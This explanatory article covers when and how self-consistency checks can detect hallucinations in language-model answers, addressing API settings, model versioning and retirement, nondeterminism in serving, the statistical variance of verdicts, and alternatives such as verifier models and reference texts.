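| FactSelfCheck | text of the samples | black-box | yes |
| SAC3 | answers to reworded questions | black-box | yes |
| Perplexity | token probabilities of the response | grey-box | no, if someone saved them |
| Self-evaluation | probability of the reply "False" | grey-box | yes, for one short query |
| Semantic entropy, original version | text and token probabilities of the samples | grey-box | yes |
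| Probes such as SAPLMA | activations for the response | white-box | no, if someone saved them |
| EigenScore | activations for several samples | white-box | yes |

Li and colleagues list semantic entropy as grey-box because they tested the version that uses token probabilities. EigenScore, which they also tested, compares the model's internal activations across samples instead of comparing the samples' text.

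The last two columns describe separate requirements. Perplexity needs token probabilities from the API, but a developer can record them when the model writes the answer and use them years later. SelfCheckGPT needs only text, but the model must still be running when the check takes place, which is usually the harder requirement to meet for old answers.

Whether a commercial API supplies token probabilities depends on the model. Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, call grey-box methods impractical for many commercial models behind restricted APIs, but a page later they say such APIs commonly expose token probabilities. Both statements can be true, and grey-box methods are impractical for at least one of the newest leading models.

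### Settings that providers fix or withhold

Several current models no longer let the caller choose a temperature. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support custom values for temperature or top_p, a related setting that excludes unlikely tokens. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 API version removed both settings and returns an error if a request includes either. Under earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models return the error for any non-default value.

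If the provider fixes the temperature, whether the check works depends on the value it chose. A fixed temperature of 0 would ruin the check. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that GPT-5 works only with its default of 1, which is the usual setting for drawing samples. If a model's default is undocumented, a user can send the same open-ended prompt several times and see whether the answers differ.

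The caller loses the option of a greedy response, so the response being tested is a random draw, like the samples. If a model puts 60% on "Leeds" and 30% on "Bristol", a user will see "Bristol" in 30% of responses. The check still works, and gives "Bristol" a higher suspicion score than "Leeds", but more of the responses it tests will be unlikely ones.

A service that silently ignores a setting is worse than one that reports an error. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers' models, ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. Someone who asks for temperature 0 for the response and 1 for the samples will get the default for both. A researcher could compare five temperatures through such a service and conclude that temperature makes no difference.

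Some APIs can return several replies to one request, which is convenient for sampling. According to the documentation for Kimi, a Chinese family of models, its API allows only one reply per request when the temperature is close to 0. This limit doesn't hinder a self-consistency check, because replies at that setting would be nearly identical anyway.

Token probabilities have become harder to get from OpenAI's leading models. In 2023, Manakul and colleagues showed a screenshot of GPT-3's web interface with the probabilities displayed. GPT-6 Astra does not return them. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support them, though GPT-5.1 still returned some. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* notes that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. If a model doesn't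 return the probabilities, an API user can use only the text-only scores.

### Input that the user can't see or send back

A developer who calls an API directly writes the system prompt and can send it again. Someone who uses a chat app usually can't see its system prompt or any notes it has stored from past conversations. Regenerating the answer in the app keeps most of this hidden input, but pasting the question into the API removes it, even if the model is the same.

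Reasoning models add more hidden input because, in a long conversation, the model may receive its own earlier reasoning along with the visible messages. Anthropic returns this reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the developer sends back with each new request. The *Claude Platform release notes* describe two restrictions on these blocks for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The API returns an error if the developer changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back a later thinking block. The blocks also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked account.

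The second restriction is more dangerous for a self-consistency check because it produces no error. When an unlinked account sends a thinking block, Anthropic drops it and processes the rest of the request. An outside auditor could replay a complete transcript, receive 20 fluent samples, and not realise that the model lacked earlier thinking it had when it wrote the original. This doesn't affect a single question with no earlier turns. Anthropic gives privacy as one reason for the rule, since a leaked transcript could otherwise expose the reasoning inside it.

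Agent systems can also alter the conversation. OpenAI's Agents API uses compaction, which condenses a long session to fit the model's input, and since October 2026 this has run in the background by default. The developer's log may therefore show the full conversation even though the model answered from a condensed version. Anthropic has a test feature that keeps the conversation on its server so that developers can send only the new messages. It deletes a conversation within an hour of its last use, so a developer who relies on it and keeps no other copy can't run the check the next day.

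Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes how safety classifiers may decline a request and how developers can choose to have another model answer it instead. An application that uses this fallback may collect 16 samples from one model and 4 from another. The user should record which model produced each sample and leave out those that didn't come from the model being checked.

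### Cached replies and failed requests

OpenAI's prompt caching keeps samples independent, although some concern about caching is justified. It saves the intermediate results of processing the start of a prompt. The model reuses these results when the same text comes again, but still generates a new answer each time.

Prompt caching makes the check cheaper because all the samples share one prompt. Suppose the prompt includes 10,000 tokens of retrieved documents and the user draws 20 samples from GPT-6.1 Sol. At OpenAI's September 2026 price of $2 per million input tokens, processing those documents 20 times costs $0.40. With caching, the first request stores them at $2.50 per million tokens and the other 19 read them at $0.10 per million, for a total of about $0.04. Caching doesn't change the cost of generating the answers.

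The check fails if the application caches whole replies. Some applications store each answer and return it when the same prompt comes again, so all 20 samples are copies of one text and every claim in it gets a perfect score. Identical replies to an open-ended prompt are a strong sign of such a cache, which the user has to bypass for the check to work.

Rate limits mostly cause delay, but the resulting errors can distort the score if the software mishandles them. The prompting variant makes 220 calls for each ten-sentence answer, so checking 1,000 answers takes 220,000 calls. OpenAI returns an error when traffic rises too quickly, sometimes with a waiting time before the next attempt. If 5 of 20 requests fail and the software stores them as empty samples, a prompted judge finds no support in those 5, so a claim that all 15 real samples support scores 0.25 instead of 0. Repeating failed requests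 or leaving them out prevents this, and refusals need the same care.

### When the model changes

Suppose a model generated the claim that Penrith was born in Leeds, and would repeat it in 90% of samples. The provider then replaces the model with one that produces "Leeds" in only 40% of samples. A user who draws 20 samples should get a suspicion score of about 0.1 from the original model and 0.6 from the new one. If the user accepts claims found in more than half the samples and flags the rest, they will accept this claim almost every time with the original model but flag it 87% of the time with the new one.

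Extra samples make this mistake more likely. The user flags the claim 68% of the time with 5 samples from the successor and 87% of the time with 20, because the larger set gives a better estimate of how often the successor repeats the claim, while the check needs the original model's rate. The error can also go the other way. If the original model would repeat a claim in 40% of samples and the successor in 90%, the claim passes the check even though it was close to a guess. The successor's agreement may still be evidence that the claim is true, but it is a second model's opinion rather than a self-consistency check.

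A model's behavior can change a lot between versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. Someone who checked a March answer with June samples could easily have found disagreement that March samples would not have shown.

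#### Names that move and names that stay

Whether an update affects a user depends largely on the model name in the request. OpenAI's chat-latest name points to the latest model in ChatGPT. In its changelog, OpenAI lists new snapshots under that name on five dates between 5 May and 7 October 2026 and promises regular updates. If a user had obtained an answer through chat-latest in July and drawn samples to check it in September, the answer and the samples would have come from different snapshots. OpenAI recommends other names for production use. The name gpt-5.6 is also an alias, which sends requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the specific name is safer to record.

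Using a specific model name removes most of this risk, but the provider can still change the software around the model. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both handled images, kept the same names, and advised developers to rerun their evaluations. In February 2026, it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said that the model's weights were unchanged.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced in its notes that text from Claude Opus 4.7 and two other existing models carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as AI-generated. Text watermarks usually work by slightly biasing the choice of tokens. If this one does, it slightly changes the distribution of samples, though it probably affects the wording more than the facts.

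Open-weight models carry a similar risk when a company hosts them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared text from commercial services with text from the original weights of four Llama models. They used a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services they tested gave a different distribution from Meta's released weights. Hosts may, for example, compress a model to save money without telling customers. The 2024 result is too old to describe today's services, but it's still a good reason to draw the samples from the same host as the response. A user can also apply the test before a check, by comparing new samples with ones saved earlier.

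#### Retirement

Eventually the provider withdraws the version altogether. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Recent models have lasted little more than a year:

| Model | Date in the model's name | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 |
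| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (planned) |

Anthropic won't retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, a year after its release. A self-consistency check can be run only while the model is available, so an answer given on the day a model is released can be checked for at least a year or so, but one given in the last week before retirement can be checked for only a few days.

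Chat products can drop a model sooner than the API does. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models in March, but kept all of them in the API. A user could still sample the model that produced an answer there, though without ChatGPT's hidden instructions. API model names tied to ChatGPT can also be short-lived. OpenAI introduced gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 3 March 2026, and its *Deprecations* page has an entry for it dated 8 May.

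Some models remain available after retirement, mostly to customers and researchers who ask. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date. Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to Claude Opus 4.1, and some cloud platforms that offer Claude set their own retirement dates. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring models. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again. If a user downloads an open-weight model and runs it locally, no one else can change or withdraw that copy.

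### Who can't run the check

The developer of the application that produced an answer is in the best position to check it, because when the answer is generated, the developer has the running model, the documents and the right account. Access gets worse as time passes.

A reader of a published article usually has only the text, and may not know which model wrote it or whether a person edited it afterwards. Guessing the prompt doesn't help much. "Write a short biography of Harold Penrith" and "Describe Penrith's bridges for a local history newsletter" would produce samples that cover different facts, so many of the article's claims could look unsupported just because the reader guessed the wrong prompt.

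A company's logs give an auditor more information, but often not enough. They may contain the questions and answers without the retrieved documents, the settings or the exact version of the model. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that their own logs don't record which build of Apple's model or which version of the operating system they tested, and that updates may change the model's behaviour. Anyone who repeated their check on an updated device could be sampling a different model without knowing it.

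Benchmarks made of stored answers have the same difficulty. Wilson and Akrout tested their detector on FELM, 4,427 sentences that people labelled correct or hallucinated. Their method scores the text in a single pass, so it doesn't need the model that wrote the sentences. Testing a self-consistency check on such a benchmark requires either the original model or samples saved with the answers. With samples from another model, the test measures agreement between two models instead. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by generating new responses and samples from open-weight models.

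Some researchers exclude closed models for these reasons. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because their developer frequently updates them and the researchers could not choose a version, so nobody could have reproduced the results. They also objected to a licence term that might have made them liable for damages. Their paper uses "self-consistency check" differently, for a test of whether a model's explanation of its own answer matches its behaviour. That test also requires only sending prompts and reading replies, so an API was technically enough to run it.

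Their objection is about repeating a study later, which is harder than checking an answer now. It is weaker where a provider offers fixed versions. For example, OpenAI released gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and a researcher who recorded that name could sample the same version for as long as OpenAI kept it running. Once a provider retires a version, the objection applies in full, because other people can't reproduce a self-consistency score published for it.

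## What happens to the check when outputs are nondeterministic?

A self-consistency check needs samples that vary, so nondeterminism doesn't break it. But the score depends on which samples are drawn, so two runs with the same model, input and settings can classify a claim differently. This matters most for claims with scores near the threshold and for comparisons between detectors.

### Two kinds of variation

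"Nondeterminism" can mean the intended randomness of sampling at a temperature above zero, or unintended variation from the serving system, the hardware and software that run the model. The unintended variation can change an answer even at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the two need different remedies. A fixed seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes the sampling repeatable, but only changes to the serving software can remove the unintended variation.

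The check relies on randomness in sampling. If the outputs were fully deterministic, all 20 samples about Penrith would give Leeds and every claim in the response would pass, which would make the check useless. The common objection that nondeterminism undermines the check is therefore mistaken.

Samples can be both random and repeatable. *Batch Invariance*, a page in the documentation for the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, gives an example with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42 that returns the same text on every run. A self-consistency check on such a system should use a different seed for each of the 20 samples and record all the seeds. Using the same seed for all 20 would produce 20 copies of one answer.

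### Why answers change at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model does a huge number of such additions for every token.

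The order in which numbers are added can depend on what other users are doing. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software divides long sums among the processor's cores differently for small and large batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is the main reason answers vary. Many people assume the cause is that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. In the paper's demonstration, repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave the same result each time, but computing one row alone gave a different result from computing it along with 2,047 others. The server would give the same results if it received the same batch again, but users can't control who else is sending requests.

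A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely. If "Leeds" has a probability of 40.01% and "Bristol" 39.99%, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the text so far, so an answer that switches to Bristol may go on to mention a school there.

Besides batch size, outputs may vary because the server splits a long prompt into pieces of different sizes or reuses stored results through prompt caching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied prompt caching by sending requests one at a time, which ruled out other users' traffic as the cause. In a self-consistency check, the server can process the prompt from scratch for the first sample and reuse the stored results for the rest.

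### How much do answers vary at temperature zero?

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so the outputs first differed in wording and detail.

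Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by as much as 15% between its best and worst runs. The table gives some results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
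|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Public relations | 92.7% | 37.3% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 63.2% | 0% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% |

The text changed much more often than the answer, but the answers also varied considerably on the harder tasks. Longer outputs varied more, as expected, since each token is another chance for a near-tie. Atil and colleagues could only guess why the outputs of models behind an API varied. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were identical every time, which suggests that the serving system causes the variation.

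### Why this variation can't replace sampling

Answers can vary even at temperature 0, but looking for disagreement there instead of using random sampling would miss most guesses. If the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 60% and "Bristol" 30%, rounding would have to close a gap of 30 percentage points to change the answer. All 20 answers would almost certainly give Leeds, despite its probability of only 60%.

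*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* defines a system's background temperature as the effective temperature that its unintended variation produces when the temperature is set to 0. If a server's background temperature were 0.05, and "Leeds" were twice as likely as "Bristol" at temperature 1, then "Leeds" would be 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely at a setting of 0, and the check would not detect the model's uncertainty.

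Variation at temperature 0 carries some information. Atil and colleagues found that answers were more stable on tasks where the models were more accurate, at least when the prompt included examples. But a near-tie may be between two phrasings of one fact, as with Feynman's birthplace. The amount of variation also depends on the server's traffic, which is unrelated to whether a claim is true. And 20 identical requests may land in the same batch, in which case their answers would probably match. According to *CoRun* (2026), most optimised GPU routines give the same result for a token wherever it sits in a batch of a given size.

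Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) expect unintended variation to affect text generated above temperature 0 as well. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, they ran prompts alongside changing sets of other requests on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less.

Nondeterminism probably has little effect on a self-consistency check. If it raised the probability of "Leeds" from 60% to 62%, the expected number of Leeds answers in 20 samples would rise from 12 to 12.4. Random sampling alone typically moves the actual count by about 2 in either direction.

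### Is deterministic serving available in 2026?

People who run open-weight models themselves can often get repeatable outputs, but not reliably for every model. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, in which a request's result doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch, but the mode is still in beta, according to its documentation. SGLang, a similar program, has had a deterministic mode since 2025 (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

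Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both programs by changing the batch, the way the server split the prompt, and the reuse of stored results. They also compared scores computed while the model wrote an answer with scores computed by reading the finished text. The next table pools their 784 comparisons per model and gives the share in which the model's raw scores for the next token matched exactly. Where a mode has two figures, they are for different versions of the component that computes attention.

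| Serving program and mode | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 36% | 10% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 100% and 100% | 27% and 57% |
| SGLang, standard | 34% | 17% |
| SGLang, deterministic | 100% and 51% | 37% and 43% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% |

Comparing scores is a stricter test than comparing texts, because tiny differences in the scores usually leave the chosen token unchanged. Vosti is the researchers' own program, and it has a formal proof that its outputs are repeatable. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so users should check the list for their model before relying on the mode.

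A quick test can also miss nondeterminism. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), batch size did not affect a small Qwen model when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, two of the three batch sizes tested each affected more than half of the model's decision steps.

Deterministic generation has mostly been considerably slower. In tests by Thinking Machines Lab, it took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, instead of 26. *CoRun* measured reductions of up to 74% in the amount of text a server could produce. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could slow down a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that such slowdowns are one reason few providers use it for ordinary traffic. The slowdown is shrinking, however. In November 2026, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues) reached 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67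 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

Commercial APIs offer much less reproducibility. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed" when using it. Microsoft tells users of its hosted models that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the reported system configuration are the same. Anthropic tells developers who used temperature 0 for reproducibility that this setting never guaranteed identical outputs.

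### How chance changes the verdict

A self-consistency score would still be uncertain even if the server were perfectly repeatable. The same 20 seeds would produce the same 20 samples each time, but a different 20 seeds could give a different score.

Suppose 60% of all possible samples support a claim, and the check flags any claim that fewer than half of the drawn samples support. With unlimited samples, the claim would always pass. The number of supporting samples among N follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of a flag is

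P(flag) = Σ C(N, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every whole number k below N/2.

A claim whose expected support is only 0.10 above the threshold can fall below it by chance. With 5 samples, this happens when 0, 1 or 2 of them support the claim, which has a probability of 32%. With 20 samples, it happens when 0 to 9 support it, which has a probability of 13%. The standard error is 0.22 with 5 samples and 0.11 with 20, so ordinary sampling variation is enough to cause it.

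If the check flags a claim with probability q, two independent runs give different verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q). The next table gives the results for claims with different levels of support.

| Share of all possible samples that support the claim | Chance of a flag, 5 samples | Chance of a flag, 20 samples | Two runs disagree, 5 samples | Two runs disagree, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
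| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 48% |
| 60% | 32% | 13% | 43% | 22% |
| 70% | 16% | 2% | 27% | 3% |
| 80% | 6% | under 1% | 11% | under 1% |
| 90% | 1% | under 1% | 2% | under 1% |

Drawing more samples narrows the range of claims whose verdicts change between runs, but a claim exactly on the threshold is still flagged about half the time. At 50% support with 20 samples, the chance of a flag is below half because a 10–10 tie passes. Many detectors use few samples, and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives 5 or 10 as typical.

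Repeated checks are more likely to disagree on long answers. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, three with 60% support and seven with over 90%. If the verdicts on the three weaker claims were independent, two runs of 20 samples each would have a 53% chance of disagreeing on at least one of them. Getting different lists of suspect claims from two checks of the same biography therefore doesn't show that the model has changed.

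A language model used as the judge also adds variation. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge at temperature 0 changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items. That judge had a different task, but at the same rate, about 3 of the 20 judgements behind a score from SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant would change on a rerun, each moving the score up or down by 0.05. The judge should be as deterministic as possible, unlike the model that writes the samples, because the judge's variation carries no useful information about the claim.

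### What this means for published scores

Rerunning the check can exactly reproduce a published self-consistency score only if the serving system is deterministic and the researchers published their seeds. Otherwise, a rerun should still give a similar score, though how similar depends on the number of questions and the number of samples.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes variation caused by generating new answers to the same questions from variation caused by the choice of questions. Repeating a test reduces only the first kind. On a set of programming tasks, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that the correlation between repeated scores on the same task ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models. This implies that unlimited repetition would remove 41% of the variance in the average score for one model but only 5% for another.

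The choice of questions alone can change a detector's score by more than the gaps between many detectors. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.79 on 400 questions, half of which the model answered wrongly. By a standard approximation, the standard error is about 0.02, so another 400 questions of the same kind could easily give 0.75 or 0.83. In the timed tests by Li and colleagues, the difference of 0.003 between SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant and perplexity could easily be noise.

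Some benchmarks vary far more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one tool-use test with the same 95 tasks and configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the model's behaviour varied and partly because the judge's did. A check with a prompted judge has the same two sources of variation, although this test did not evaluate hallucination detectors.

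Individual verdicts can also change while the average stays stable. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it one token at a time. Changing the type of GPU or the numerical precision barely affected overall accuracy but changed the results on 3% to 10% of individual programming tasks. A steady AUROC therefore doesn't assure users that a hallucination detector's verdict on a particular claim is stable.

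### Making the results repeatable

The easiest remedy is to store the response, the samples and the judge's verdicts. Anyone can then recompute the published score exactly, or try a different scoring rule on the same data, without the overhead of deterministic serving. Researchers should also record the prompt, the settings and the exact model version, since a rerun on another version tests a different model.

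Stored samples don't show how much the score would change with new ones, so the score from a single run should be reported with an interval. If 12 of 20 samples support a claim, the Wilson method, a common choice for small samples, gives a 95% interval of 39% to 78% for the true share. For 3 of 5 samples, the interval is 23% to 88%. When all samples support a claim, the interval starts at 57% for 5 samples and 84% for 20, so full agreement among 5 samples is much weaker evidence than full agreement among 20.

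Researchers comparing detectors should run them on the same responses and samples and look at the differences question by question. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison for evaluations in general, because it tests both methods on the same easy and hard questions.

They should also repeat the whole run with new samples. *Beyond Leaderboards* treats a difference as real only if it is larger than the spread of the repeats. Suppose one detector scores 0.71, 0.73 and 0.74 in three runs, and another scores 0.76, 0.77 and 0.78. The averages differ by 0.043, but the two ranges, 0.03 and 0.02, add up to 0.05, so the difference doesn't count. The rule is strict, since every run of the second detector beat every run of the first, but it guards against reporting an improvement that another run would not reproduce.

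Lowering the sampling temperature is the wrong way to make the check more repeatable. Miller advises against it as a way to reduce variance in evaluations, and in a self-consistency check it also removes the information the samples are meant to provide. Two runs would agree more often, but only because the lower temperature made the model look more certain than it is.

The choice of threshold also affects how often verdicts change between runs. Suppose 200 claims each have 50% support, and the user draws 20 samples per claim. With a threshold at 50%, about 97 of those claims would get a different verdict on a second run. If the user instead flagged every claim with less than 75% support, only about 8 would change, because the check would flag nearly all of them both times. A stricter threshold also flags more true claims, so the user should look at where the scores cluster and then test candidate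 thresholds on graded examples. If no threshold avoids the cluster, it is more honest to mark the claims near the threshold as undecided and draw more samples or send them to a person.

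## What can be checked when the original model cannot be sampled?

When a user cannot sample the original model, they can still compare a stored answer with another model's answers or a reference text, or run a trained detector on the answer. These methods can find false claims, sometimes better than a self-consistency check would. But they don't show how uncertain the original model was, unless someone saved its samples or a record of its internal state while it was running.

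### Another model's token probabilities

Manakul and colleagues tested one substitute by giving GPT-3's biographies to LLaMA-30B, an open-weight model, and recording the probabilities it assigned at each token. Two of their scores measure how improbable GPT-3's tokens were under LLaMA, using either the average over a sentence or its least likely token. The other two use the entropy of LLaMA's distribution over the next token, regardless of which token GPT-3 wrote. The table gives each score's correlation with the human scores for whole passages, multiplied by 100.

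| Score | From GPT-3's own probabilities | From LLaMA-30B's |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability, average | 57.04 | 21.72 |
| Improbability, least likely token | 57.83 | −22.83 |
| Entropy, average | 55.52 | 33.80 |
| Entropy, highest | 52.48 | 35.57 |

The score that performed best with GPT-3's probabilities performed worst with LLaMA's. Its correlation was negative with LLaMA, meaning that accurate biographies tended to score as less predictable than false ones. A user relying on this score would have flagged the accurate biographies first.

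Manakul and colleagues blame differences in style. If GPT-3 writes that Penrith "hailed from" Leeds and LLaMA would have written "was born in", LLaMA gives "hailed" a low probability even if it gives "Leeds" a high one. The entropy scores don't penalise the unexpected word itself, which may be why they performed better. But style alone doesn't obviously explain a negative correlation, since it should add noise rather than reverse the order. Perhaps the accurate biographies contained more rare names and exact dates, which a weaker model would give low probabilities, but Manakul and colleagues didn't test this.

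Larger versions of LLaMA did better. The correlation for the average improbability score rose from −2.71 with 7 billion parameters to 13.33 with 13 billion and 21.72 with 30 billion. A current open-weight model might do better still.

The experiment replaced GPT-3's probabilities with LLaMA's, but GPT-3 wrote the samples in every self-consistency test in the paper, even when ChatGPT judged them. Samples from another model might avoid much of the style problem, because a judge that compares meanings can match "hailed from Leeds" with "was born in Leeds". The poor results with LLaMA therefore don't rule out using another model's samples.

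A second model's probabilities can be more useful when that model answers the question itself. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, put the same multiple-choice questions to GPT-4 and Llama 2, then used Llama's probability for its own choice as the confidence in GPT-4's answer. They ranked the questions by confidence and averaged GPT-4's accuracy over every cut-off, from only the highest-confidence questions to all of them. A random ranking would score 73.5%, GPT-4's overall accuracy on the 12 datasets. GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5%. Llama's probabilities scored 82.1%, slightly below the 82.8% scored by a method that drew five samples from GPT-4.

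This works because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. The score measures how hard the question is, so it is the same whichever answer GPT-4 gave. If Llama is uncertain where Penrith was born, "Leeds" and "Bristol" are rated equally doubtful. The method also needs the original question, and it can't show which claim in a long biography is false.

### Samples from a verifier model

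A user who has the question can sample answers from a verifier model and compare the stored answer with them. SAC3 and the two-stage method use a verifier alongside the original model, but here all the samples come from the verifier. The check then measures agreement between two models, so it can flag a true claim that the original model had learned well but the verifier had not learned.

Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tested one system that compared each answer with new answers from the same model and another that compared it with answers from GPT-4o mini. The task, part of a yearly language technology competition, was to mark the hallucinated parts of answers that various open-weight models had written in 14 languages. Both versions matched each token with its closest counterpart in every alternative answer, took the median similarity, and marked tokens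 whose median fell below a threshold.

The competition scored systems by overlap, the number of characters that both the system and the human annotators marked divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark 10 characters and the system marks 15, with 8 in common, the overlap is 8/17, or 47%. The next table gives average results for the ten languages that had graded examples for tuning and for the four that did not.

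| Method | Ten languages with graded examples | Four languages without |
|---|---|---|
| Mark everything | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Samples from the original model | 40.9% | 28.1% |
| Samples from GPT-4o mini | 46.9% | 41.5% |
| Ask GPT-4o mini to mark the errors | 51.7% | 49.9% |

The verifier's samples were clearly better for detecting hallucinations than the original model's, but the comparison favoured the verifier. Many of the original models were small, and the verifier, GPT-4o mini, could probably answer more of the questions correctly. The sampling temperatures, some as low as 0.1, also put self-consistency at a disadvantage because it relies on variation between samples, which a verifier that can answer correctly doesn't need.

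Asking GPT-4o mini to mark the errors worked best on average and needed no samples. Self-consistency did better in some languages, such as Finnish (60.1% against 53.8%) and French (57.1% against 48.6%). Wastl and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini could answer the questions in these languages but was worse at locating the mistakes in another model's answer. In the four languages where they looked at answers from models with more than 8 billion parameters, self-consistency usually beat asking GPT-4o mini directly, though some of these comparisons used fewer than 30 answers.

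Someone who doesn't know which model wrote an old text also can't choose a threshold tuned for that model. Wastl and colleagues tuned a threshold for each model that had written answers. In the four languages without graded examples, they had to borrow thresholds from other languages or models, and self-consistency then did barely better than marking everything. Performance dropped much less in the version with GPT-4o mini.

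### A reference text

If a reliable text on the subject exists, the user can compare the answer with that instead. Manakul and colleagues repeated their test using the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article on each person in place of the 20 samples, and again measured the correlation with human scores for whole passages.

| SelfCheckGPT variant | With 20 samples | With the Wikipedia paragraph |
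|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 78.32 | 85.90 |
| Entailment classifier | 74.14 | 78.84 |
| BERTScore | 58.18 | 58.71 |
| Question answering | 61.07 | 57.26 |
| Word counts | 64.71 | 28.67 |

Both variants that check support directly improved. Word counts failed because one paragraph is too short to show how common a word is. Prompting's AUC-PR rose most, from 53.19 to 65.26, for finding wholly false sentences in passages that weren't entirely invented. It barely rose, from 93.42 to 93.59, for finding false sentences of any kind.

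With a reference text, checking a ten-sentence answer also takes only ten comparisons and no samples, instead of 220 calls. Unlike a self-consistency check, this method can catch an error that the model always repeats.

The experiment was an easy case because the dataset already paired each biography with the right article. In practice, the user has to find a source that covers the claims. An article's opening paragraph leaves out most of a person's life, so a judge that treats omitted details as unsupported will flag true ones. Manakul and colleagues point out that nobody can keep a database for every possible use of a language model.

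When a source is available, though, researchers trust it more than agreement between samples. To test their self-consistency method on single facts, Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 5,488 facts from the same GPT-3 biographies with Wikipedia and label which were true. They then scored the method against these labels.

### Checkers trained to compare a text with its source

Some companies train a model specifically for this comparison. Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from documents, uses one called HHEM to rank language models by how faithfully they summarise. Each language model summarises more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. HHEM reads each article with its summary and gives a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

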